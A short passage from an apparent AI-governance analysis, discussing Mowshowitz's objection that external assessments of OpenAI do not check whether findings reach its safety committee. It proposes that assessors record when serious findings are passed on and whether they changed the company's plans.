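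Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. They cover models and monitoring, so they may reveal a dangerous model without showing whether the SSC heard about it. A Transluce follow-up planned for early 2027 comes closest to checking this, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

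Assessors could fill the gap by recording, for each serious finding, when the company learned of it, when the SSC or the LTBT's trustees received it, and whether the body's response changed the company's plan. They could do this without revealing any technical detail, and readers would learn things about the body's conduct that they can't learn from its charter.
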